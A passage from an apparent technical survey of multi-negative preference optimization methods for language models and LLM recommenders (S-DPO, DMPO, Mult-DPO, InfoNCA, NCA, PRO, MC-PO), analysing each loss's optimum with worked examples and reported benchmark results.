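At the optimum, the exponentiated score is proportional to P/Q. For that to happen when π_θ = P, the score has to be

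log π_θ(y | x) − log Q(y | x)

plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. This is the logQ correction. S-DPO with β = 1 subtracts log π_ref instead, which suits SPIN's negatives but not random ones. For uniform negatives, log Q is a constant, so the right score is simply log π_θ. The fine-tuned model can still serve as the starting point for training, but it has no place in the loss.

*On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with a loss that drops the reference model, mainly to save computation, and uses β · log π_θ as the score. With β = 1 and uniform negatives, this change alone would recover P.

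Ding and colleagues also require the positive to score higher than the negatives by a margin, which exaggerates preferences, and they take extra negatives from other users in the batch. Unlike a two-tower model, a language model has to process each title again for each user. They avoid this by reusing the log-probability computed for a similar user, which is not the correct score for the current user. They report a 13% improvement in recommendation performance and less popularity bias. Because they changed several things at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the reference model.

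### Results on books, music and films

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on data from Goodreads (books), LastFM (music) and MovieLens. They measured how often each model named the correct item from a list that also included 20 random items. Random guessing would succeed 4.8% of the time. GRU4Rec is a conventional recommender, and LLaRA is a language model fine-tuned with additional signals from a conventional recommender.

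| Method | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 0.387 | 0.262 | 0.375 |
| LLaRA | 0.529 | 0.451 | 0.474 |
| DPO, one negative | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.495 |
| DPO, three separate pairs | 0.663 | 0.641 | 0.495 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.526 |

Ordinary DPO accounts for most of the lead over LLaRA. Putting three negatives into one softmax instead of three pairs adds less than a point on Goodreads and LastFM. The gain on MovieLens is larger in percentage points, but with a tenth of the 943 users held out for testing, it corresponds to 50 correct answers instead of 47. The softmax saves computation because the model scores the positive once instead of three times.

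They also compared S-DPO with fine-tuning alone for three other language models on LastFM and MovieLens. With eight negatives, S-DPO scored 4 to 7 points higher in five of the six cases. The exception was Mistral-7B, the strongest model in the comparison, on LastFM, where fine-tuning alone scored 0.783, S-DPO 0.782 and DPO 0.742.

On LastFM, the hit rate kept rising as Chen and colleagues increased the number of negatives from 1 to 15. The optimum is the same for any number of negatives, so the improvement must come from training. With 20 wrong candidates, a single random negative has a 5% chance of being the strongest one, while a set of 15 has a 75% chance of including it. They also tried β from 0.1 to 5. Low values reduced both the hit rate and the share of valid answers, so any ranking gain from a small β did not appear in these short training runs.

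### When more negatives make the model worse

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that adding negatives can lower accuracy even while the training loss keeps falling. They call this preference optimization collapse. It was most severe for DMPO, a loss that puts the average implicit reward of the negatives inside DPO's σ:

loss = −log σ( r̂(y⁺) − (1/K) · Σᵢ r̂(yᵢ) )

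The table shows hit rates on LastFM. MPPO is another loss with several negatives, and DynamicPO is Hu and colleagues' remedy.

| Loss | Best result without DynamicPO | 19 negatives | 19 negatives with DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.633 (3 negatives) | 0.594 | 0.685 |
| MPPO | 0.692 (5 negatives) | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| S-DPO | 0.675 (19 negatives) | 0.675 | 0.684 |

S-DPO did not collapse. Its hit rate rose steadily from 0.639 with one negative to 0.675 with 19.

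Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the dominance of easy negatives, to which the fine-tuned model already assigns a much lower probability than to the positive. Only 6.3% of DMPO's negatives were at least about as likely as the positive, and this share rose to 7.6% during training instead of shrinking. DMPO weights all negatives equally, so the easy ones supply nearly all of the downward gradient.

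An example shows how S-DPO differs from DMPO. Suppose β = 1, the positive has an implicit reward of 0, one hard negative has 2, and 14 easy negatives have −3. The hard negative outranks the positive, but the average of all 15 negatives is −2.67, so DMPO's loss is only 0.07 and its gradient on the hard negative's reward is 0.004. S-DPO's loss is 2.2 and its gradient is 0.81, almost 200 times as large. Making the easy negatives even less likely would keep lowering DMPO's loss, but S-DPO's loss stays high until the hard negative's reward falls relative to the positive's.

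Averaging also changes DMPO's optimum. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and uniform negatives, it moves from (0.769, 0.154, 0.077) with one negative to about (0.87, 0.07, 0.06) with very many. This shift exaggerates the implicit rewards without changing their order, so it doesn't explain a drop in the hit rate. Such a drop more likely comes from limited training and capacity, combined with the weak push on hard negatives.

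DynamicPO keeps only the hard negatives. If any negatives are more likely than the positive under the current model, it uses those. Otherwise, it sorts the negatives into three clusters by log-likelihood and uses the most likely cluster. On average, 3.4 of 15 negatives remain. It also adjusts β for each one, but the selection matters far more. On LastFM with 15 negatives, the full method raised DMPO's hit rate from 0.585 to 0.666, and removing the selection lowered it to 0.588.

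DynamicPO's benefit for S-DPO is less certain, because it improved S-DPO by less than one point and differences between runs can evidently reach almost two. With one negative, DMPO and S-DPO are the same loss, yet Hu and colleagues report 0.622 for one and 0.639 for the other.

Selecting hard negatives also has a drawback. Random negatives include some items that the user would have liked. This normally does no harm, as with in-batch negatives under a softmax, but DynamicPO upsets the balance between upward and downward pushes. It keeps a likely item among the negatives whenever the positive is less likely, but often drops the less likely item when the roles are reversed. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) warns that always picking the highest-scoring wrong item often penalizes something the user would have chosen.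 Its method instead draws at random from the top-scoring items, which makes repeated penalties on the same item less common.

### Several chosen items at once

Users often like several items, and S-DPO can use only one positive at a time. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the exact probability that k positives all rank above the negatives requires a sum over the k! possible orders of the positives. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace it with a simpler event: k independent draws from the softmax over all the candidates produce each positive exactly once. Up to a constant, the loss is

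loss = −Σ log [ exp(r̂(y)) / Σ exp(r̂(y′)) ]

where the outer sum runs over the positives and the inner sum over all the candidates, including the other positives.

They prove that this is an upper bound on the exact loss. The gap is at most (k − 1) · log(1 + A/B), where A and B are the total exponentiated implicit rewards of the positives and negatives. For two positives and two negatives with equal rewards, the exact probability is 1/6 and the approximation gives 1/8. More or harder negatives increase B and tighten the bound.

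The bound compares two losses but doesn't show that either has the right optimum. Mult-DPO has the same double counting as S-DPO, and with few negatives it adds another error because it pushes every positive in a set toward an equal share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Mult-DPO works best when the positives are about equally relevant.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters against the entire catalogue. The scores below are NDCG@5, which gives more credit the higher the correct items appear in the top five. Standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035.

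| Training | Goodreads, 0.5B | MovieLens, 0.5B | Reddit, 0.5B | Goodreads, 3B | MovieLens, 3B | Reddit, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (BigRec) | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| DPO | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| S-DPO | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.110 | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Mult-DPO beat S-DPO in all six columns. S-DPO scored below fine-tuning alone in five of them, although it had usually scored higher in Chen and colleagues' tests.

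The difference may come from the test. Twenty random items from LastFM's catalogue of 4,606 include one of the ten strongest rivals to the correct item only about 4% of the time. S-DPO is also trained to tell the correct item from random ones. Ranking the full catalogue requires placing the correct item above all its strongest rivals, and training on random negatives rarely prepares a model for this. In line with this, Mult-DPO's results on Goodreads improved when Zhu and colleagues drew its negatives from the current model.

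β was selected separately for each dataset, and the best value on Goodreads was 0.005. The optimum would then raise P to the 200th power, so a 1% advantage in P would become a sevenfold advantage in the model. The model would be useless for estimating probabilities, but it would rank items almost exactly as P does.

### Does bias fall as 1/√k?

A theorem in Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, seems to offer a general argument for using more samples. Their method, MPO, contrasts a set of preferred responses with a set of rejected ones:

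loss = −log [ Σ exp(r̂(y)) over preferred responses / Σ exp(r̂(y)) over all responses ]

This is the S-DPO loss when there is one preferred response. By the theorem, "alignment bias" is at most σ/√k when each prompt has k preferred and k rejected responses.

For a response attribute such as length, the bias is the gap between the attribute's average under the trained model and its average over all acceptable responses. The attribute's largest standard deviation for any single prompt is σ. The proof takes a sample of k acceptable responses to a prompt and uses the standard result that their average typically misses the true average by at most σ/√k. It then sets the trained model's average equal to the sample's average. The proof doesn't use the loss or the rejected responses.

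The theorem therefore bounds the sampling error of an average. It assumes that training reproduces the average of the preferred responses, which rules out any bias from the objective. The same proof would apply to S-DPO, for which the conclusion is false. Let the attribute be 1 for answer C and 0 otherwise. Its true average in our example is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.46, so the bound for k = 100 is 0.046. But S-DPO's optimum gives C a probability of 0.077, which is off by 0.22 for any k.

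The assumption doesn't hold for MPO either. Suppose two preferred responses have 100 and 300 words. MPO's loss tends to zero as the probability of the rejected responses approaches zero, whether the model always writes the short response, always writes the long one or mixes them. The loss therefore doesn't force the average length to be 200 words.

The bound is very loose even for sampling error, because independent errors also cancel across prompts. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so one acceptable response per prompt would bring the overall average within about σ/250 of the true average.

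MPO performed well in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, Llama 3 8B improved steadily as Gupta and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from two to eight. With UltraFeedback's existing responses, MPO's length-adjusted win rate was 18.4% for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, compared with 16.6% and 16.9% for DPO. A version with one preferred response against several rejected ones, as in S-DPO, reached 15.2% and 17.3%, so adding negatives alone did not reliably help.

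## InfoNCA and NCA: noise-contrastive estimation with scored responses

MPO and S-DPO sort responses into preferred and rejected ones, but some datasets also record how good each response is. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to every prompt from 0 to 10. Developers who train with DPO often keep only the best response and one other chosen at random, which discards half the responses and all the scores. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts the ranking and binary objectives of noise-contrastive estimation into two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, that use all the responses and their scores.

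### Guessing which model wrote a response

The target is the usual optimum for a reward with a KL penalty (leaving out the prompt x):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Chen and colleagues write α for the penalty's coefficient and use β only in the implicit reward r̂.

For InfoNCA, imagine a set of K responses, one written by π* and the rest by the reference model. The probability that π* wrote response i is proportional to π*(yᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ). Z cancels, so this probability depends only on the scores:

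wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

The loss trains the model to make the same guesses from its implicit rewards:

InfoNCA loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log [ exp(r̂(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r̂(yⱼ)) ]

NCA considers one response at a time and asks whether π* or the reference model wrote it. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that π* wrote it is exp(r/α)/(Z + exp(r/α)), and the model's estimate is σ(r̂). The loss is

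NCA loss = −Σᵢ [ wᵢ · log σ(r̂(yᵢ)) + (1/K) · log σ(−r̂(yᵢ)) ]

The first term pushes each implicit reward up in proportion to its weight, and the second pushes them all down equally. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so a response gets a net upward push if its weight is above 1/K.

Chen and colleagues prove that both methods have π* as their optimum, given the exact Z, β = 1, unlimited data and a flexible enough model. InfoNCA determines the implicit rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, while NCA also determines that constant, which is −log Z.

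DPO is a limiting case of InfoNCA with K = 2. As α approaches zero, the higher-scoring response gets all the weight and the InfoNCA loss becomes the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues' default of α = 0.01 is already close to this limit, because on a 0 to 10 scale, a response that scores one point higher gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight.

### Estimating Z from the same responses

The theorems weight each response by exp(rᵢ/α)/Z, where Z is an average over everything the reference model could write. The losses above replace Z with the average over the K responses in the set, which turns the weight into K · wᵢ. (Dividing the whole loss by K gives the formulas as written.)

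This replacement is harmless for InfoNCA because it multiplies all the terms for a set by the same positive number, which changes only how much each set counts. Each set's cross-entropy is lowest when the implicit rewards equal r/α plus a constant, and the same implicit rewards achieve this for all sets at once. The optimum is therefore unchanged for any K and, as in DPO with judged pairs, does not depend on the source of the responses. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives InfoNCA directly in this form, as a KL divergence between two distributions over a finite set of candidates, with no Z to estimate.

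NCA is different because its two terms have to balance for each response separately. Let E[w] be a response's average weight over all the sets that contain it. Its contribution to the loss is proportional to

−E[w] · log σ(r̂) − (1/K) · log σ(−r̂)

Setting the derivative to zero gives E[w] · (1 − σ(r̂)) = σ(r̂)/K. The odds σ/(1 − σ) are exp(r̂), so

r̂ = log(K · E[w])

*MCLR* (2026) uses the same response-by-response argument to find the optimum of a related binary loss. The correct implicit reward would be log[exp(r/α)/Z]. NCA instead divides exp(r/α) by its average over a small set of K responses that includes the response itself, so a high reward also raises the average. Because a response's weight can't exceed one, its implicit reward can't exceed log K.

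In the three-answer example, exp(r/α) is proportional to 5, 4 and 18 for A, B and C. With K = 2, C is paired with A 60% of the time and gets a weight of 18/23. It is paired with B 30% of the time and gets 18/22, and with another C 10% of the time and gets ½. Its average weight is 0.765, so NCA multiplies its reference probability by 1.53, although the correct factor is 3. These are the optima with β = 1:

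| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, any K (equals target P) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NCA, K = 2 | 0.586 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| NCA, K = 4 | 0.559 | 0.235 | 0.206 |
| NCA, K = 16 | 0.518 | 0.210 | 0.272 |
| NCA, K = 100 | 0.503 | 0.202 | 0.295 |

With few responses per prompt, NCA stays too close to the reference model. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the error comes from the small number of responses for each one. Z depends only on the rewards, so one could estimate it from many extra scored responses without training on them.

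Judged pairs give the same result. The chosen response has a weight of 1 and the rejected one 0, so a response's average weight is its win rate. For C this is again 0.765. NCA converges to (0.586, 0.261, 0.153), whereas DPO would recover the target from the same data.

A small β changes this considerably, because log K limits the implicit reward, not the model's probabilities. With β = 0.1 and K = 2, an implicit reward of log 2 corresponds to a 1,024-fold increase in probability. The three separate optima in our example would then sum to 7.6. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the model cannot reach all three and ends up at about (0.35, 0.07, 0.59). InfoNCA with the same β gives C a probability of 0.99998. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.01 or 0.1, so their theorems do not describe the optima of the runs they report.

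### Why the likelihood of chosen responses falls

Chen and colleagues designed NCA to fix a well-known problem with DPO, which often makes the chosen responses less likely during training. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount.

Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. If β = 1 and the chosen response should win with odds of 10 to 1, the loss is lowest whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002. If the data covered every possible response, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine the individual probabilities, but with two responses per prompt, almost all the probability belongs to responses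 outside the training data.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. It explains why the likelihoods can fall, but not why they usually do. They fall partly because the same network parameters determine the likelihoods of both responses. When the two responses are similar, lowering the likelihood of the rejected one also tends to lower that of the chosen one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that this can move probability to responses with the opposite meaning, so that training a model to refuse unsafe requests makes it less safe. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

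*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sensible objective and a bad one can lead to exactly the same DPO loss. The sensible one uses the usual KL penalty, which covers all responses, and the bad one uses a weaker penalty that covers only the responses in the data. Under the weaker penalty, if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the ones in the data, the optimum cuts the probability of every response in the data to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. The paper proposes a penalty whose minimum is at the reference probability instead of below it.

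A falling likelihood is not always a mistake. In our example, the target lowers A's likelihood from 0.6 to 0.5 even though A wins most of its comparisons with B. A fall is more worrying in mathematics, where, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, only a few responses are correct.

### How NCA holds likelihoods in place

For a pair with one chosen and one rejected response, the NCA loss becomes

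−log σ(r̂(y⁺)) − ½ · log σ(−r̂(y⁺)) − ½ · log σ(−r̂(y⁻))

NCA's first training step points in the same direction as DPO's and is half as large. The two losses diverge once the likelihoods start to fall. Suppose the chosen response's implicit reward has dropped to −1 and the rejected one's to −3. Because the margin is already 2, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with an equal gradient weight of only 0.12. NCA pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.60 and the rejected one down with only 0.02, so its update mostly restores the chosen response's lost likelihood.

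β determines how tight this anchor is. With β = 0.1, a response with an implicit reward of −1 is already 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. The anchor also limits increases, because the implicit reward of a response that is chosen every time settles at log 2, and raising it further brings no gain.

NCA therefore anchors the likelihood of each response, but it converges to the wrong distribution when K is small. InfoNCA has the right optimum for its rewards at any K, but its loss depends only on the differences between responses in a set, so their likelihoods can all fall together.

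### A regularizer that covers unseen responses

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), Guo and colleagues' method, keeps DPO's comparisons and adds the missing anchor. They begin by splitting the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, into two parts with the same total gradient:

−β · average of s(y) · log π_θ(y) + ½ · average of KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)))

The score s(y) is the response's average win rate minus ½, so the first part raises responses that win more than half their comparisons. The second part ignores the labels and penalizes the model for predicting anything but a tie. If this penalty covers every response, it is zero only when the model equals the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes the penalty on the labelled pairs alone, and Guo and colleagues identify this restriction as the source of the underdetermination.

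PRO avoids the sum over all responses that the full penalty would require by treating everything outside the labelled data as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This takes almost no extra computation. In the version for pairs, this amounts to DPO with additional comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has nearly all the probability and its implicit reward stays close to zero, which gives the labelled responses a fixed point of comparison.

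Guo and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is higher for preferred responses than for unseen ones, and lower for rejected responses. With a single pair, the chosen response therefore ends up above its reference probability, because its ratio is the largest and the ratios average to one under the reference model. They also derive how strong the penalty must be for an optimum to exist.

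PRO assumes these ties, since nobody judged the unseen responses. If the data in our example compare only A and B, PRO treats C as average and keeps its probability near 0.1, although the target is 0.3. Staying near the reference model is usually safer than leaving C's probability unconstrained, as DPO does, but it doesn't recover the optimum for responses outside the data.

### Results on general instructions

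Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one pass over UltraFeedback. MT-bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against a baseline model. For the last column, people compared each model's answers with those of the model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over DPO |
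|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.20% | n/a |
| DPO, best response and a random other | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best response with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage over DPO trained on all six pairs to their theorems, which guarantee the right optimum. That is doubtful, because with α = 0.01 the best-scoring response takes nearly all the weight. This makes InfoNCA almost the same as S-DPO with the best response as the positive, and it makes the theoretical optimum far more extreme than anything a single training pass would reach. The advantage more likely comes from how the losses divide the gradient among the responses.

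Removing the reference model from the losses, so that the score is β · log π_θ, lowered InfoNCA's MT-bench score from 7.63 to 4.65 and NCA's from 7.52 to 5.82. Without π_ref, the target gives fluent text no more probability than other text with the same reward. A language model therefore needs this term, although a recommender with uniform negatives can do without it.

To measure the effect of K, they always kept the best response and varied how many others accompanied it:

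| Method and test | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-bench (out of 100) | 73.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-bench (out of 100) | 73.2 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

If NCA's bias at small K mattered much here, NCA should have gained more than InfoNCA from the extra responses. It gained less. Both methods probably benefited mainly from seeing more examples of mediocre answers. (An alternative to adding responses is to choose harder negatives, as *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) does.)

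Guo and colleagues compared the methods on the same dataset and tried a range of β values for each. The table gives each method's best result. AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length, ARC consists of science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-bench | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.69 | 4.87 | 51.54 | 2.40 |
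| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 61.77 | 19.22 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 58.62 | 26.43 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 61.26 | 29.02 |

NCA and DPO each won two of these four tests. PRO matched or beat both on everything except ARC, where it was half a point behind DPO. In a separate run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a fixed β of 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer during training while its win rate dropped. PRO's response length and win rate stayed steady, as one would expect if the anchor keeps the model from drifting towards text unlike the examples.

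### Results in mathematics and coding

NCA's largest reported advantage is in reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems, and on pairs from UltraFeedback. They compared NCA with DPO, with β = 0.1 for both.

| Test | 7B: start | DPO | NCA | 8×7B: start | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
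| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average of eight tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The likelihood of the chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. Chen and colleagues think this explains the gap, since the chosen solution is often the correct one. The larger model's results fit this explanation well, because DPO damaged skills the model already had, while NCA preserved them and improved them slightly. For the smaller model, nearly three quarters of NCA's lead over DPO comes from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple word problems. The same β also restrains the model by different amounts under the two losses, so a larger β might have protected the DPO models.

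Later projects used NCA for long mathematical reasoning, with smaller gains. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, as positives and failed attempts by their own 32-billion-parameter model as negatives. Training raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 73.0 to 75.8, but lowered its score on the 2025 AIME from 64.3 to 63.4. Scores can differ by about one point between runs of their evaluation.

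If pairs are constructed by drawing positives from P⁺ and negatives from Q, the average weight of a response is P⁺/(P⁺ + Q), so NCA's implicit reward tends to log[2P⁺/(P⁺ + Q)]. Unlike DPO's log(P⁺/Q), NCA's reward has an upper limit, as in relative density ratio optimization.

In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models with NCA on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The average score over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.5 to 36.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 45.1 to 46.0 for the 3-billion, 55.1 to 56.6 for the 7-billion, and 69.8 to 70.8 for a newer 4-billion model. Repeated runs of the smallest model varied by about 0.6 points, which is about the size of its gain. SimPO, a loss that compares responses without a reference model, reached 36.6 on the smallest model, so omitting the reference model did no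 visible harm there.

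## MC-PO: drawing rejected responses in proportion to the model's own reward

Developers often have several rejected responses to a prompt but train on only one, usually a random one or the lowest rated. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Zhuotong Chen and colleagues at Amazon introduce Monte-Carlo-based Preference Optimization (MC-PO). This method instead favours rejected responses that have a high implicit reward under the model being trained, because these are the hardest for the model to distinguish from the chosen response.

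### Rejected responses as samples for a partition function

The Amazon team builds a probability model from the implicit reward r̂:

p_θ(y) = μ(y) · exp(r̂(y)) / Z_θ, where Z_θ = Σ μ(y′) · exp(r̂(y′))

Here μ is the distribution that supplies candidate responses. Fitting p_θ to responses from the target P by maximum likelihood means minimizing −r̂(y₀) + log Z_θ for each chosen response y₀. The team estimates the partition function Z_θ by averaging exp(r̂) over y₀ and M candidates from μ. Up to a constant, this gives the Softmax-DPO loss, with y₀ as the positive and the M candidates as the negatives. When M = 1, it is the DPO loss, so a rejected response in DPO can be read as a single sample for estimating the partition function. InfoNCA has a similar derivation, but the Amazon team concludes from theirs that better ways of estimating the partition function should also be better ways of picking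 rejected responses.

The argument has a gap, because p_θ is not the language model's distribution, π_θ. If the fit is perfect, p_θ equals P, and π_θ follows the constructed-pair formula, π_θ ∝ π_ref · (P/μ)^(1/β). p_θ and π_θ coincide when μ = π_ref and β = 1. But then Z_θ is the sum of the language model's probabilities, which is always 1, so there is nothing to estimate and the likelihood loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Z_θ is unknown only if β differs from 1 or the candidates come from a source other than π_ref. The team set β to 0.01 in its experiments.

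### Contrastive divergence and the sampling kernel

Contrastive divergence is a method for training models whose partition function is impractical to compute. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed starting from a real data point and taking one random step towards points that have high probability under the model. Training then raises the score of the data point and lowers the score of the point where the step ended.

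The rule for the random step, called a kernel, must leave the model's distribution unchanged. If the data already follow that distribution, the end points do too, and the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Taking only one step also keeps the variance low, because the end point usually resembles the starting point. Hinton compares this to using matched pairs in a clinical trial.

MC-PO's kernel works as follows:

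1. Take the chosen response y₀ and draw M candidates from μ.
2. Give each of the M + 1 responses a weight of exp(r̂).
3. Pick one response with probability proportional to its weight, and use it as the negative.

Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 1 and three other candidates have rewards of 1, 0 and −2. The kernel picks among the four with probabilities of 41%, 41%, 15% and 2%, respectively. If it picks the chosen response as the rejected one, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel, and the model learns nothing from that example. The offline method takes its candidates from an existing dataset, so it doesn't generate text during training, but it must recompute the sampling weights as the model changes, which adds about 30% to the training time.

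The kernel comes from *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that the ranking objective of noise-contrastive estimation, which has the same form as the Softmax-DPO loss, is contrastive divergence with this kernel, except that it averages over the kernel's possible picks instead of sampling one.

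In the three-answer example, the pushes cancel at the target. Let μ = π_ref = Q and β = 1, so that a model matching P has exponentiated implicit rewards of 0.833, 0.667 and 3 for A, B and C. With one candidate per prompt, the probability that A is the chosen answer, C is the candidate and the kernel picks C is 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.783 = 0.039. The probability that C is the chosen answer, A is the candidate and the kernel picks A is also 0.3 · 0.6 · 0.217 = 0.039. The other pairs balance in the same way, so the plain contrastive-divergence gradient is zero at P, even with one candidate.

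### Why the implicit reward settles at half its proper value

MC-PO puts the picked response into the DPO loss, whose gradient is already weighted by σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)), so the implicit reward affects both the pick and the weight. At the target, the push that lowers C relative to A becomes 0.039 · 0.783 = 0.031, while the opposite push becomes 0.039 · 0.217 = 0.009, so training moves a model already at the target away from P.

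To find where it ends up, assume that the chosen responses come from P and that there are many candidates from μ. Assume also that each response has its own score, that steps are small, and that training treats the kernel's probabilities as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. With many candidates, the negatives follow the distribution N ∝ μ · exp(r̂). For any source N, the constructed-pair formula puts the optimal implicit reward at log(P/N), up to a constant. Training can rest only where the implicit reward is optimal for the negatives that it produces itself:

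r̂ = log(P/μ) − r̂ + constant, so r̂ = ½ · log(P/μ) + constant

The language model then converges to π_θ ∝ π_ref · (P/μ)^(1/(2β)). In the example, this is the square root of P · Q, rescaled to sum to one, which gives (0.567, 0.254, 0.179) instead of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). C, which the reference model underrates most, gets less than half the increase it should.

If the chosen response stays in the draw, as in the kernel above, the result is exact for any number of candidates. The total weight in the denominator is the same whichever of two answers is the chosen one, so it cancels when we compare their pushes. An implementation might instead draw only from the rejected candidates, so that every example gives a usable pair. The shift then grows with the number of candidates:

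| Candidates to draw from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO, equals target P) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.233 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| Very many | 0.567 | 0.254 | 0.179 |

The halving also occurs without constructed pairs. If a Plackett-Luce ranking determines the chosen response in a set, and the kernel then samples the negative from the whole set, the same comparison of pushes gives an implicit reward of half the true reward, whatever the source of the responses.

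However, it matters that the model takes only small steps between draws of negatives. If developers picked all the negatives at the start of a round and trained to the optimum before picking again, the implicit reward would alternate between zero and log(P/μ). With β = 1 and μ = π_ref, the model would alternate between the reference model and P.

### Correcting for the pick

The logQ correction removes the shift if it uses the distribution from which the negatives actually come. That distribution includes the factor exp(r̂), so we subtract the current value of r̂ from each score and treat it as a fixed number c(y):

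loss = −log σ( [r̂(y⁺) − c(y⁺)] − [r̂(y⁻) − c(y⁻)] )

At each step, both brackets are zero, so σ is ½ for every pair. Because c is fixed, the gradient of r̂ is not zero, and the update becomes half the plain contrastive-divergence update. This constant weight of ½ is the central result of *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (Omer and Michaeli, 2020). The update is the exact gradient of a loss for distinguishing data from model samples, but that loss changes at every step. Earlier work had shown that contrastive divergence generally has no single fixed objective.

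Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, had found a similar result for the binary objective of noise-contrastive estimation. If a fresh copy of the model supplies the noise at every step, and the classifier uses that copy's probabilities, the average gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient. As in the correction above, the copy's probabilities have to stay fixed during differentiation.

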